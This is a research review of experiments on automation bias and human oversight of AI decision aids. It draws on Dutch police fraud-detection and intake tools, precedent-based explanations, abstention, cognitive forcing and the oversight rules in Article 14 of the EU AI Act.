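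| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 | +10.6 (not significant) |

In four of the five groups, people benefited from precedents only when the precedents determined the decision. Seeing and sorting 15 relevant cases was not enough. Unless ties between precedents account for the difference, some participants must have marked a set of precedents as applicable and then decided against them. This is evidence against the idea that people automatically defer to precedent.

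The fifth group had the reverse pattern and did better when free to decide. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators were unusually lenient in ambiguous cases, which may have left less difference between rules and precedents. Chen and Zhang tested each method against rules, but a significant gain for only one method does not prove that the two methods differ.

The experiment seems to support the web shop tool, in which precedents force outcomes. But it treated past decisions as correct, so someone who departed from the precedents because they thought the community had made a mistake would have counted as wrong. The experiment therefore shows that binding precedents help people reproduce a group's standard, but it does not show whether people would notice a bad precedent.

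Unlike fraud analysts, its participants also had to decide whether each past case was similar enough to count, so they had to look for differences. In the web shop tool, the a fortiori constraint selects the precedents, and the analyst sees one that the tool has already found to apply. The analyst can still distinguish it by adding a new factor, but the procedure doesn't require them to look for one.

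### Arguments for and against

The rule-based method can also give reasons, in the form of arguments. In *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, Scheffers (2023) studied which of these arguments people would choose as an explanation. The study asked 127 people to explain the outcome of various scenarios, and their choices seemed to match formal definitions of a relevant argument. People preferred short explanations made up of *direct defenders*, which are arguments that attack an attacker of the claim. Scheffers cautions that the difficulty of the task may have affected the results.

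An explanation can match the ones people give and still do little to make them critical. In the example of John's bicycle, the postal strike is an argument against fraud, and the postal company's missing record of the tracking code defeats that argument. Someone who prefers direct defenders would explain the conclusion "fraud" by mentioning the missing record. This sounds natural and is easy to follow, but it gives only the argument that defends the conclusion, and a reader who wants to challenge the conclusion needs to know what could still defeat it.

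*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several experiments in which one-sided explanations in ordinary language caused over-reliance, because people tended to believe a long, plausible explanation without checking its accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this would reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance as much.

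The results above suggest that showing both sides does not automatically make people more critical. The diabetes experiment showed people a past situation in which the opposite advice had been right, and they still followed the advice more often than people who saw no examples. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested advice split by type of input, which can reveal that the inputs conflict. This measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong advice. Neither experiment presented a direct argument that the advice was wrong, so stronger dissent might have a different effect.

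In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, Peters, Bex and Prakken describe a way to build arguments for and against a predicted outcome from precedents. Two imaginary players, a proponent and an opponent, argue about a new case. The proponent cites a precedent with the predicted outcome. The opponent can point out where the new case is weaker than the precedent, or cite a precedent with the opposite outcome. The proponent can then reply that the new case is stronger in other respects that make up for the weakness.

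In their invented example, a classifier has labelled an incident with three casualties and simple weapons as terrorism. The proponent cites a terrorist attack with 15 casualties and sophisticated weapons. The opponent objects that three casualties make the new incident a weaker example of terrorism. The proponent answers that the simple weapons compensate for this, since sophisticated weapons suggest organised crime in this example.

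The user sees an objection that a precedent alone would not show. But in the original version of this game, by Prakken and Ratsma, the proponent could always win, because a reply was allowed even if the new case had no compensating strengths. Prakken and Ratsma wanted to be able to justify any prediction of any classifier. Wrong predictions therefore got winning arguments too, and a user who sees an objection defeated may be more convinced than one who never saw it.

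Peters and colleagues use the game to make the classification itself. In their version, the proponent needs a real strength to compensate for a weakness. Sometimes neither outcome has a winning argument, which they regard as useful information. They compared the method's accuracy with that of standard classifiers on four datasets and found it similar to that of decision trees on some tasks. This comparison did not measure how the arguments affect the people who read them.

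Even if showing both sides reduces over-reliance, it may lead to worse decisions. Suppose counterarguments make analysts reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice, but also five points more of the right advice. With a system that is right two-thirds of the time, accuracy rises by about 3.3 points. With one that is right 90% of the time, it falls by 2.5 points, because there is much more right advice to reject by mistake. When a system is already good, counterarguments therefore have to raise the rejection rate for wrong advice much more than for right advice.

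### Citizens and the intake tool

The best evidence from the police tools is about citizens. In *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021) built a mock version of the intake tool and asked people to use it to report online fraud. The researchers gave all participants the same recommendation, varied only the explanation, and then had them decide whether to file a report.

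*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. Its first experiment, with 717 people, tested an explanation of how the algorithm works in general, a reason for the particular recommendation, and both together. The second, with 1,005 people, tested whether it helped to tell citizens what else they could do to get the result they wanted.

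Accounts differ on how much the type of explanation matters. According to the 2021 summary, the type made a limited difference. In Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, Nieuwenhuizen says that a reason for the particular decision had a substantial effect, but a general description of the algorithm had only a small one.

Even a small effect of the general description of how the tool works supports the persuasion hypothesis. That description is the same whether the tool's advice to a particular citizen is right or wrong, so it can't help that citizen judge the advice. The published article suggests that people may trust the advice more because they see the government making an effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains.

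Everyone got the same recommendation, so the experiments could not test whether explanations help people distinguish good advice from bad. They measured trust, and more trust is an improvement only when the advice is right.

The police acted on the findings. Nieuwenhuizen rewrote all the texts in which the intake tool advises citizens not to file, adding a specific reason to each. According to Utrecht University, 72% of the people who received this advice under the old texts filed a report anyway. In the experiment, giving a reason lowered the figure to 9.4%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for real complainants, who may have lost money, and the second is for survey participants. The university's article was published before anyone knew how the new texts worked in practice.

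Suppose, though, that the new texts had the full effect. Imagine that 1,000 people receive the advice not to file, that 50 of them really are victims of fraud, and that these 50 react to the advice like everyone else:

| | Old texts (72% file anyway) | New texts (9.4% file anyway) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the 950 people who are not victims | 684 | 89 |
| Reports from the 50 victims | 36 | 5 |

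The police would have about 595 fewer unnecessary reports to process, but they would also lose about 31 reports from real victims. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many victims the tool wrongly turns away, which the police cannot learn from the complaints they receive.

The content of a reason affects whether a citizen can catch such an error. One of the new reasons is that the citizen has not waited long enough, which they can check against the delivery date. Another is that the police have listed the web shop as trustworthy, a judgement the citizen cannot check. If the shop is on the list by mistake, a more convincing text will discourage the complaints that could have exposed the mistake.

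### From these experiments to fraud analysts

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a fortiori precedents help professional users catch wrong advice. Van Woerkom tested the theory on datasets, as did Peters and colleagues. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) involved medical experts, but it concerned arguments about a diagnosis rather than a fortiori precedents.

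The closest thing to a test at the fraud centre is a small usability study. Ekhart designed an interface for the web shop tool, improved it over five rounds with the tool's developers, then had three of the centre's analysts use it to assess real web shops. Ekhart concluded that the design allowed fast and accurate decisions. But the study was about how to display the features that count for or against a shop, and three analysts are too few to show whether reasons change how often people follow wrong advice.

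The finding that reasons persuade people is the most likely to carry over, since it appeared in several different settings, including a copy of a police tool. A fortiori precedents may be even more persuasive than ordinary examples, because users can doubt whether an ordinary example is similar enough, but with an a fortiori precedent they are told that the new shop is at least as strong on every recorded point. However, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that reasons had no significant effect on police officers' trust, so professionals may be harder to persuade than citizens.

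The benefit that Chen, Liao and colleagues found is less likely to carry over, because it probably depended on examples that could contradict the AI. But precedents have an advantage over those examples, because the web shop tool bases its advice on them. If an analyst finds that a precedent was a mistake, and no other precedent forces the same outcome, the advice has lost its basis. In the study, the AI's prediction did not come from the similar cases, so a flaw in one of them did not necessarily mean that the prediction was wrong.

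How much this helps depends on where the error is. If a colleague wrongly cleared shop A, the reason cites that shop, so the analyst can see its fake payment option and object. If a program wrongly recorded that the new shop has a trustmark, the reason lists the trustmark in the shop's favour, and the analyst has to open the site to discover the mistake. If the decisive fact is that the photographs come from another trader, and the tool has no factor for this, neither the precedent nor the comparison shows it.

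In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) draw on research at the Dutch police's AI laboratory and argue that explanations are only one of several influences on whether officers rely on advice appropriately. They think an explanation should ideally give an officer grounds to follow the advice, reject it or cross-check it. A precedent gives an analyst grounds to follow the advice and sometimes to reject it. To cross-check it, the analyst can use the web shop tool's list of facts that would change the advice. But when the precedents already force a stable outcome, that list is empty and the precedent is the only reason the analyst sees.

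## How do people act when the system is undecided or lacks facts?

A precedent-based system can respond to an analyst checking a web shop in three ways. It can give no advice when the precedents don't settle the case. It can give provisional advice, for example that the shop seems trustworthy unless payments turn out to go to a foreign account. Or it can mark its advice as final when no missing fact could change it.

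Silence, provisional advice and a final label could each make an analyst more careful or less. When the system gives no advice, the analyst has nothing to approve and has to investigate, but may also take the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Provisional advice shows what work remains, but it also contains a verdict, and an analyst in a hurry may stop reading there. A final label is meant to reduce checking and probably will, which makes it less likely that somebody finds an error by chance. Researchers have tested silence and hedged answers, but there seems to be no experiment on final labels, so what follows about them is reasoning.

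### When the system gives no answer

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. An AI model had *deferred* on all 80 photographs, meaning its prediction was too uncertain to use and a person had to decide. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's tentative answer, and 20 with both. The tentative answers were right half the time.

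| Share of correct answers | Tentative answer hidden | Tentative answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Message that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues published. Participants did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its answer. The researchers suggest that the message made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, though they did not test this.

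The tentative answers lowered accuracy overall, even though half of them were right. Without the deferral message, a right answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so they had little to gain, but they were close to guessing when it was wrong, which made them easier to sway. With effects of that size, showing the answer would help only if it were right more than about 63% of the time.

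The web shop tool's sample advice resembles the version with both messages. Odekerken's general method shows only the status "Unstable", which is closer to the version that worked best. But Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other tasks, and a provisional verdict about a shop may well be right more than 63% of the time.

The reason for abstaining is also different. The AI deferred on photographs that both it and people found hard to judge, but a case that no precedent settles may be easy for people. For example, the earlier shop with 500 complaints is undecided, yet few analysts would hesitate over it. If many undecided cases are like this, people won't concentrate harder when they see the word "undecided".

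When an AI abstains from some decisions, it can also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. One group saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random, while the other always got advice. Everybody got advice on the last two decisions. There, people who rated their own financial skills highly accepted the advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38.2% if it had not. For everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

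Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts tire of weighing every recommendation against their own judgement, and that they get a rest when the system abstains. The researchers estimate that this relief accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 points. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) also reports a "scarcity effect", in which people responded more to advice when they got less of it.

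This might interest a police force whose fraud staff ignored their tool. But the financial advice was always sound, so the experiment could not show whether the self-rated experts had also become more willing to accept bad advice.

### Silence about part of a case

A system can also answer some questions about a case and leave others unanswered. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician made treatment decisions for nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Each cause needs its own treatment.

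The first three cases came without AI predictions. In the other six, one group saw the AI's prediction for every cause. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, since a real system would not withhold only wrong predictions. The table covers only the predictions withheld from the second group.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
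|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's predictions stopped the unneeded treatments that those predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without AI. All of them had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They may have read a withheld prediction as a negative one anyway, or the causes still displayed may have come to mind more easily.

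Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed to the rise.

An analyst could make the same mistake with a list of facts to check. If the list contains the payment option but not the terms page, the omission means only that the terms page can't change what the precedents force, but the analyst may take it to mean that the page is fine.

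### Scores built on wrong inputs

The clinicians knew that some predictions were missing, but a system can also lack facts without showing it, as happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

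The county later found that some database queries had been returning zero instead of the real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it only because of the error. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their decisions moved closer to the correct scores after the tool was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it. For example, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, compared with 58% before.

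The workers had other information they could use to correct the scores. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the original records, which still held the right values. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The tool displayed only a score, not the values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the values might have exposed the error, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the records.

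The evidence is limited because the errors were not randomly assigned and even a correctly calculated score only estimates risk. Workers also followed most of the false mandatory labels, though they would have investigated some of those calls anyway.

The web shop tool displays the facts behind its advice, so it could discourage analysts from looking at the site itself. Suppose a shop has a trustmark and a terms page, and the program that counts complaints fails and returns zero. If the tool stores the zero as a fact, shop A makes the new shop Stable-PRO, and the analyst sees a shop with no complaints. If the tool instead treats every number of complaints as possible, the shop is Unstable, because shop A does not settle cases with more than ten complaints, and the number of complaints appears on the list of facts to check. The method can guard against the kind of error that occurred in Allegheny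 County, provided the software distinguishes a true zero from a failed search.

Two later field experiments suggest that a sound score can work well with other information. In *Better Together?* (2025), giving child-protection workers access to an algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers did not follow its predictions mechanically, and notes of their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to information that complemented the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score next to the usual case records. Access to the score led to more services for the children at highest predicted risk and to fewer later reports of maltreatment.

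### When the human knows more than the system

A fraud analyst may notice that a shop has copied its photographs, which is information the tool has no factor for. In experiments, people use such knowledge, but not always well.

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues had 664 people estimate house prices with help from a model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, three of which the model lacked. After 12 practice houses, they made good use of the two most informative missing facts, even if nobody had told them the model lacked these facts. Their estimates were on average about $17,800 closer to the true price than the model's.

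For each house, some participants saw a reminder that highlighted the facts the model lacked. Those with more experience of browsing for homes relied more on a combination of the model's estimate and the missing facts, but the reminders did not make participants' estimates significantly more accurate. A single notice at the start made less experienced participants' estimates worse. The task was also easier than fraud work, since all eight facts fitted on one screen and participants learned the true price after each practice house.

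Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for the same advantage in real work at Georgia State University, where an algorithm flags at-risk students and advisers decide how to help them. They estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions may have drawn on things the algorithm could not observe, such as a student's money problems. Their statistical test can't prove that this knowledge made the interventions work.

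People may have more trouble judging how much their knowledge is worth. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they know something valuable. According to Schechtman and colleagues, that research found that people rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is valuable and too little when it is not. An analyst with this habit would give copied photographs the same weight as a vague unease about the shop's logo.

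Another mistake is to count the same fact twice. Radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues did not allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). A fraud analyst would make this mistake by treating a missing trustmark and the tool's advice as separate reasons for suspicion when the advice is based on that missing trustmark.

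### Hedged answers

Language models can express doubt in words or numbers instead of abstaining, and the wording affects how people respond. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased trust.

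Villavicencio and colleagues then tested where in an answer the uncertainty should appear. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw doubtful words highlighted, and one saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each.

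Highlighting words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram did not change agreement, but participants who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty scores. They also searched the web less. One participant wrote that they had not checked because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate.

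Of these displays, the diagram is the most like the arguments that the police tools build, so the drop in checking is a warning for those tools. The drop did no measurable harm in the experiment, perhaps because the questions were so hard that searching the web didn't help much. A test payment, by contrast, can directly expose a fake payment option.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence through repeated experience, mainly by learning from errors. To learn this way, fraud analysts would need to find out which advice was wrong, but they may never hear about a shop they wrongly took offline.

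### What a "final" label could do

An analyst may easily confuse a stability label with a confidence score and read "Stable-PRO" as "this advice is certainly right", even when the advice rests on a mistaken precedent.

Suppose 1,000 shops are labelled "trustworthy, final", but 20 have fake payment options and were labelled wrongly because of a mistaken precedent. Analysts would make a test payment at 40% of the shops without the label and at 5% with it. If each payment takes half an hour and always exposes a fake option, the label saves 175 hours, but 19 fraudulent shops go undetected instead of 12. This might still be worthwhile if analysts spend those hours on unstable cases, where a payment can expose more fraud. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

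The label may be even more persuasive when it replaces provisional advice. An analyst who makes a suggested test payment and then sees the status change to final may feel they have verified the shop, though they have verified only one fact about it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studies how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations that come without a probability. But its AI produced recommendations the same way throughout, so the paper does not show what happens when advice changes from provisional to final.

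Naming a fact to check could help or harm people's judgment. The notes from the child-protection experiment suggest that advice can lead people to useful information. But *HoT* (2025), which has a language model highlight the facts that support its answer, found that highlights can make people more confident in wrong answers too. An analyst who sees "check the payment option" may make a payment they would otherwise have skipped, or may make it and then not look at the photographs.

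To find out, researchers could give analysts realistic shop files and vary the following independently:

- whether the advice carries no label, a provisional label or a final one
- whether the tool names a fact to check
- whether the advice is right, and if not, whether the error is in a recorded fact, in a precedent or in something the tool has no factor for
- how long a check takes

Some files should contain a decisive fact that is missing from the tool's list, because only those files can show whether the list draws analysts' attention away from facts it omits. A group without advice would show what analysts check on their own. The researchers would also have to record every check the analysts make, not only their verdicts.

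By the usual statistical standards, such an experiment would need only about 80 independent decisions per label to detect a fall in checking from 40% to 20%. However, decisions by the same analyst are not independent, so a small fraud centre would probably have to recruit participants from elsewhere.

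## Which safeguards reduce undue deference, and what does the law require?

An analyst who approves a fraudulent shop may never have opened its website, or may have noticed that the trustmark looked forged and approved the shop anyway because the tool is usually right. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx call failing to look at the evidence *weak* automation bias and deferring to the tool despite contrary evidence *strong* automation bias. Requiring people to look can help against the weak form but does little against the strong form, because the analyst already has the evidence and trusts the tool more.

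Like counterarguments, other safeguards against deference can also make people reject good advice. If the tool is right in a share *s* of cases, a safeguard that lowers acceptance of both wrong and right advice raises accuracy only when

(fall in wrong advice followed) / (fall in right advice followed) > *s* / (1 − *s*),

with both falls in percentage points. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, the safeguard has to stop more than nine points of wrong advice for each point of right advice it costs. For a tool that is right two-thirds of the time, it has to stop more than two. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, and the police may not.

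### Deciding before seeing the advice

The tool can hide its advice until the analyst has recorded a judgement. The analyst then has an opinion to compare with the advice, and can't overlook a disagreement.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. The radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI tool, which showed its findings either from the start or only after they had entered a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so the safeguard reduced deference to good advice as well as bad. They also found the tool less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Surprisingly, they took no longer than those who saw the AI's findings from the start.

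People can also keep their first answer even when an AI's suggestion correctly contradicts it, as many participants did in the earlier experiment.

A fraud centre would lose much of the benefit of its tool if analysts had to judge every shop without the tool's advice. It could instead hide the advice on one shop in ten, chosen at random. This would not prevent undue deference on the other nine, but it would regularly give the police analysts' judgements to compare with the tool's advice. The analysts would still depend on the facts the tool had collected.

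### Having to engage before the advice appears

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. One version makes them decide before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this version with two others, one that showed the advice only on request and one that made people wait for it. The 199 online participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates.

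Participants in the forcing designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so the people who most need a safeguard may benefit least.

The participants were not professionals, and the main finding concerns wrong advice. A delay comes before good advice as well as bad, so it may lower acceptance of both. Officials who dislike a delay may also spend it on other work. The web shop tool avoids this problem by requesting a test payment, because an analyst cannot fulfil that request just by waiting.

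### Questioning the analyst

A *reflection machine* is a program that questions the user's decision instead of giving advice. It might ask why the user trusts a recommendation, or point out that a patient is unusual for the proposed diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people are less likely to defer to such a program because it asks questions rather than asserting facts. That seems right for an open question such as "What would change your mind?", but it is less clear for a question that contains a fact, because the fact can be wrong.

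Police officers have tried a simple version. Venhuizen (2022), in *The Functional Preference of Policemen when Using a Reflection Machine*, a bachelor's thesis, simulated preventive frisking, in which Dutch police search people in a designated area for weapons. Five officers and, in a pilot, nine students watched short video clips of pedestrians and decided whether to frisk a particular person. After some decisions the program stepped in and let them change their answer. It used three kinds of intervention:

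- a question about certainty, such as how sure the officer was and why
- information about the local population, such as the share of passers-by who carry luggage
- information about the officer's own record, such as the share of people they had chosen to frisk so far

Venhuizen had expected participants to find the population facts most relevant, but overall they preferred the questions about certainty. They generally liked the interventions. A police trainee Venhuizen interviewed beforehand was more doubtful and said the idea sounded like a machine for criticising people.

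The thesis measured participants' opinions of the program, not whether it improved their decisions, and the clips had no right answers. Half the participants heard a made-up story that an algorithm had picked out the pedestrians, but none received any advice, so the thesis did not test deference either. It therefore doesn't show whether a reflection machine makes officers reject bad advice, good advice or both.

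Answering questions can also become routine. An analyst who has to rate their certainty on every shop may soon click "very certain" out of habit. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on what the user writes. These would make it harder to answer without thinking but would take more time, and they limit their proposal to decisions without severe time pressure.

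### Supplying reasons against the advice

*Defeaters* are built-in warnings that a system's advice may be wrong. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who proposed them, distinguish two kinds. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the data behind the advice, for example by reporting that the search for complaints failed. A *rebutting* defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they confront the user with evidence for another answer.

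A precedent-based tool could produce both. Suppose a new shop has a trustmark, a terms page, a fake payment option and four complaints. An analyst cleared shop A despite a fake payment option and ten complaints, and that precedent forces the outcome "trustworthy" for the new shop. No precedent forces "fraudulent", but shop C comes close. It also had a terms page and a fake payment option, and an analyst judged it fraudulent with only two complaints. The new shop is better than C only in having a trustmark.

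If the tool displayed shop C next to shop A, the analyst would see that the advice depends on the trustmark, and might check whether the trustmark is genuine. The analyst might also ask why a colleague cleared A. The a fortiori constraint does not require the tool to display C, because C does not settle the new case, so the designers would have to add a search for precedents that narrowly fail to force the opposite outcome.

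This would be a more direct challenge than the two-sided explanations in the experiments described earlier, but nobody seems to have tested it on fraud analysts. Near misses would appear beside correct advice too, and would lead some analysts to reject it. If nearly every shop came with a near miss, analysts would probably stop reading the near misses. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge the overload and the risk that users ignore the warnings, and leave it to research in each field to determine the right number of defeaters.

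### Weighing options without a recommendation

Another approach is to remove the recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis.

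In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system that showed people the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. People decided more accurately and relied on the AI less than with a system that made recommendations, although under-reliance rose slightly. This is one of the few safeguards with a measured gain in accuracy after accounting for this under-reliance, but the experiments did not involve officials.

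*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a collection of *reasoning cues*, separate pieces of information that can each influence a decision. The researchers first observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician had AI help on three of the cases and none on the fourth.

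The cues came from the hundred past patients most similar to the new one. They included:

- features that made the patient typical or unusual among those hundred
- the share of the hundred who died or later needed a stronger drug
- how often earlier clinicians had chosen a particular treatment, and whether more than 60% had chosen the same one
- a recommended treatment

Some cues helped the physicians resolve contradictions in the patient's data, and others led them to consider an alternative or settle on a plan. Some physicians resisted using AI information at all. The others valued cues that fitted the problem they were working on and gave them new information.

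The study could not show that cues reduce deference, because it had only five or six decisions for each combination of case and interface, and nobody can be sure which sepsis treatment would have been best. It is still the closest of these studies to precedent-based advice, because several of its cues summarise what colleagues did in similar cases. Sivaraman and colleagues also note that conventional tools tend to be most accurate on straightforward cases, where experts need them least. The web shop tool has the same limitation, since it gives firm advice when a precedent decides the case and none when the analyst has to weigh competing considerations. For an undecided shop, it could display the closest precedents on both sides without choosing between them.

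### Examining the premises

An analyst can also examine the premises behind a decision before making it. Jain proposes an assistant that keeps a list of these premises and marks each as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The assistant blocks the decision while any of its premises is draft or contested, unless the expert explicitly overrides the block and the system records the risk.

In Jain's example, a physics teacher wants to move a student on to harder material once the student gets 80% of routine exercises right. The student scores 85% but cannot explain the law he is applying. The assistant marks the premise "a high score means he understands" as contested, and suggests asking him to explain the idea and use it in a new situation. To keep the work manageable, it raises only premises that would change the decision if they were false.

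This could fill a gap in the web shop tool. When shop A makes a new shop Stable-PRO, the tool lists nothing to check, but the advice still depends on the premise that an analyst was right to clear A. An assistant like Jain's would list that premise, and someone would have to defend it before the next shop could be cleared. The drawback is that analysts would have to defend old decisions as well as make new ones. Jain predicts fewer wrong acceptances and fewer wrong overrides, but the proposal is a position paper without an experiment.

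### Planted errors and override rates

The planted errors proposed earlier to test the web shop tool could also train analysts, if the analysts learn afterwards what they missed.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an automated aid for finding faults in a simulated industrial process. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. This was a laboratory study, so it doesn't show how long the effect would last among people who do the job every day.

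Planting errors could lead analysts to reject a considerable amount of good advice. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids. Explaining why an aid might err restored their trust, even when the aid was unreliable. A fraud centre that plants errors should therefore tell analysts afterwards which ones it planted, so that they don't blame the tool.

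Planted errors give an imprecise measure of how often analysts catch mistakes unless there are many of them. If analysts catch 30 of 50, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 46% to 72%. The centre would also have to reveal each test before sending the decision to SIDN, or SIDN might take an honest shop offline.

Override rates are easier to collect but less informative. Suppose the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and analysts override it in a share *o*. Even if every override was justified, they caught at most *o*/*e* of the errors. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and the override rate is 2%, analysts caught at most 40% of the errors and followed at least 60% of the wrong advice. A high override rate doesn't show that analysts are catching errors, because they may be rejecting good advice. To estimate *e*, the police would need the independent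 checks on a sample of shops described earlier.

It also matters what officials are accountable for. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, people made fewer errors of commission and omission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a different part of the task. By the same reasoning, a fraud centre that judges analysts by the number of shops they process could see more approvals without checks.

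### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight in the EU's AI Act. The rule covers *high-risk* systems, a category that the Act defines by what a system is for. A provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

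- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The Act identifies automation bias as a particular concern in systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits the police tools well. But it only requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. A provider could include a warning in the manual and argue that it has complied, although none of the experiments above suggests that a warning alone would change much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does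 not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The analysis also describes an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police work if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

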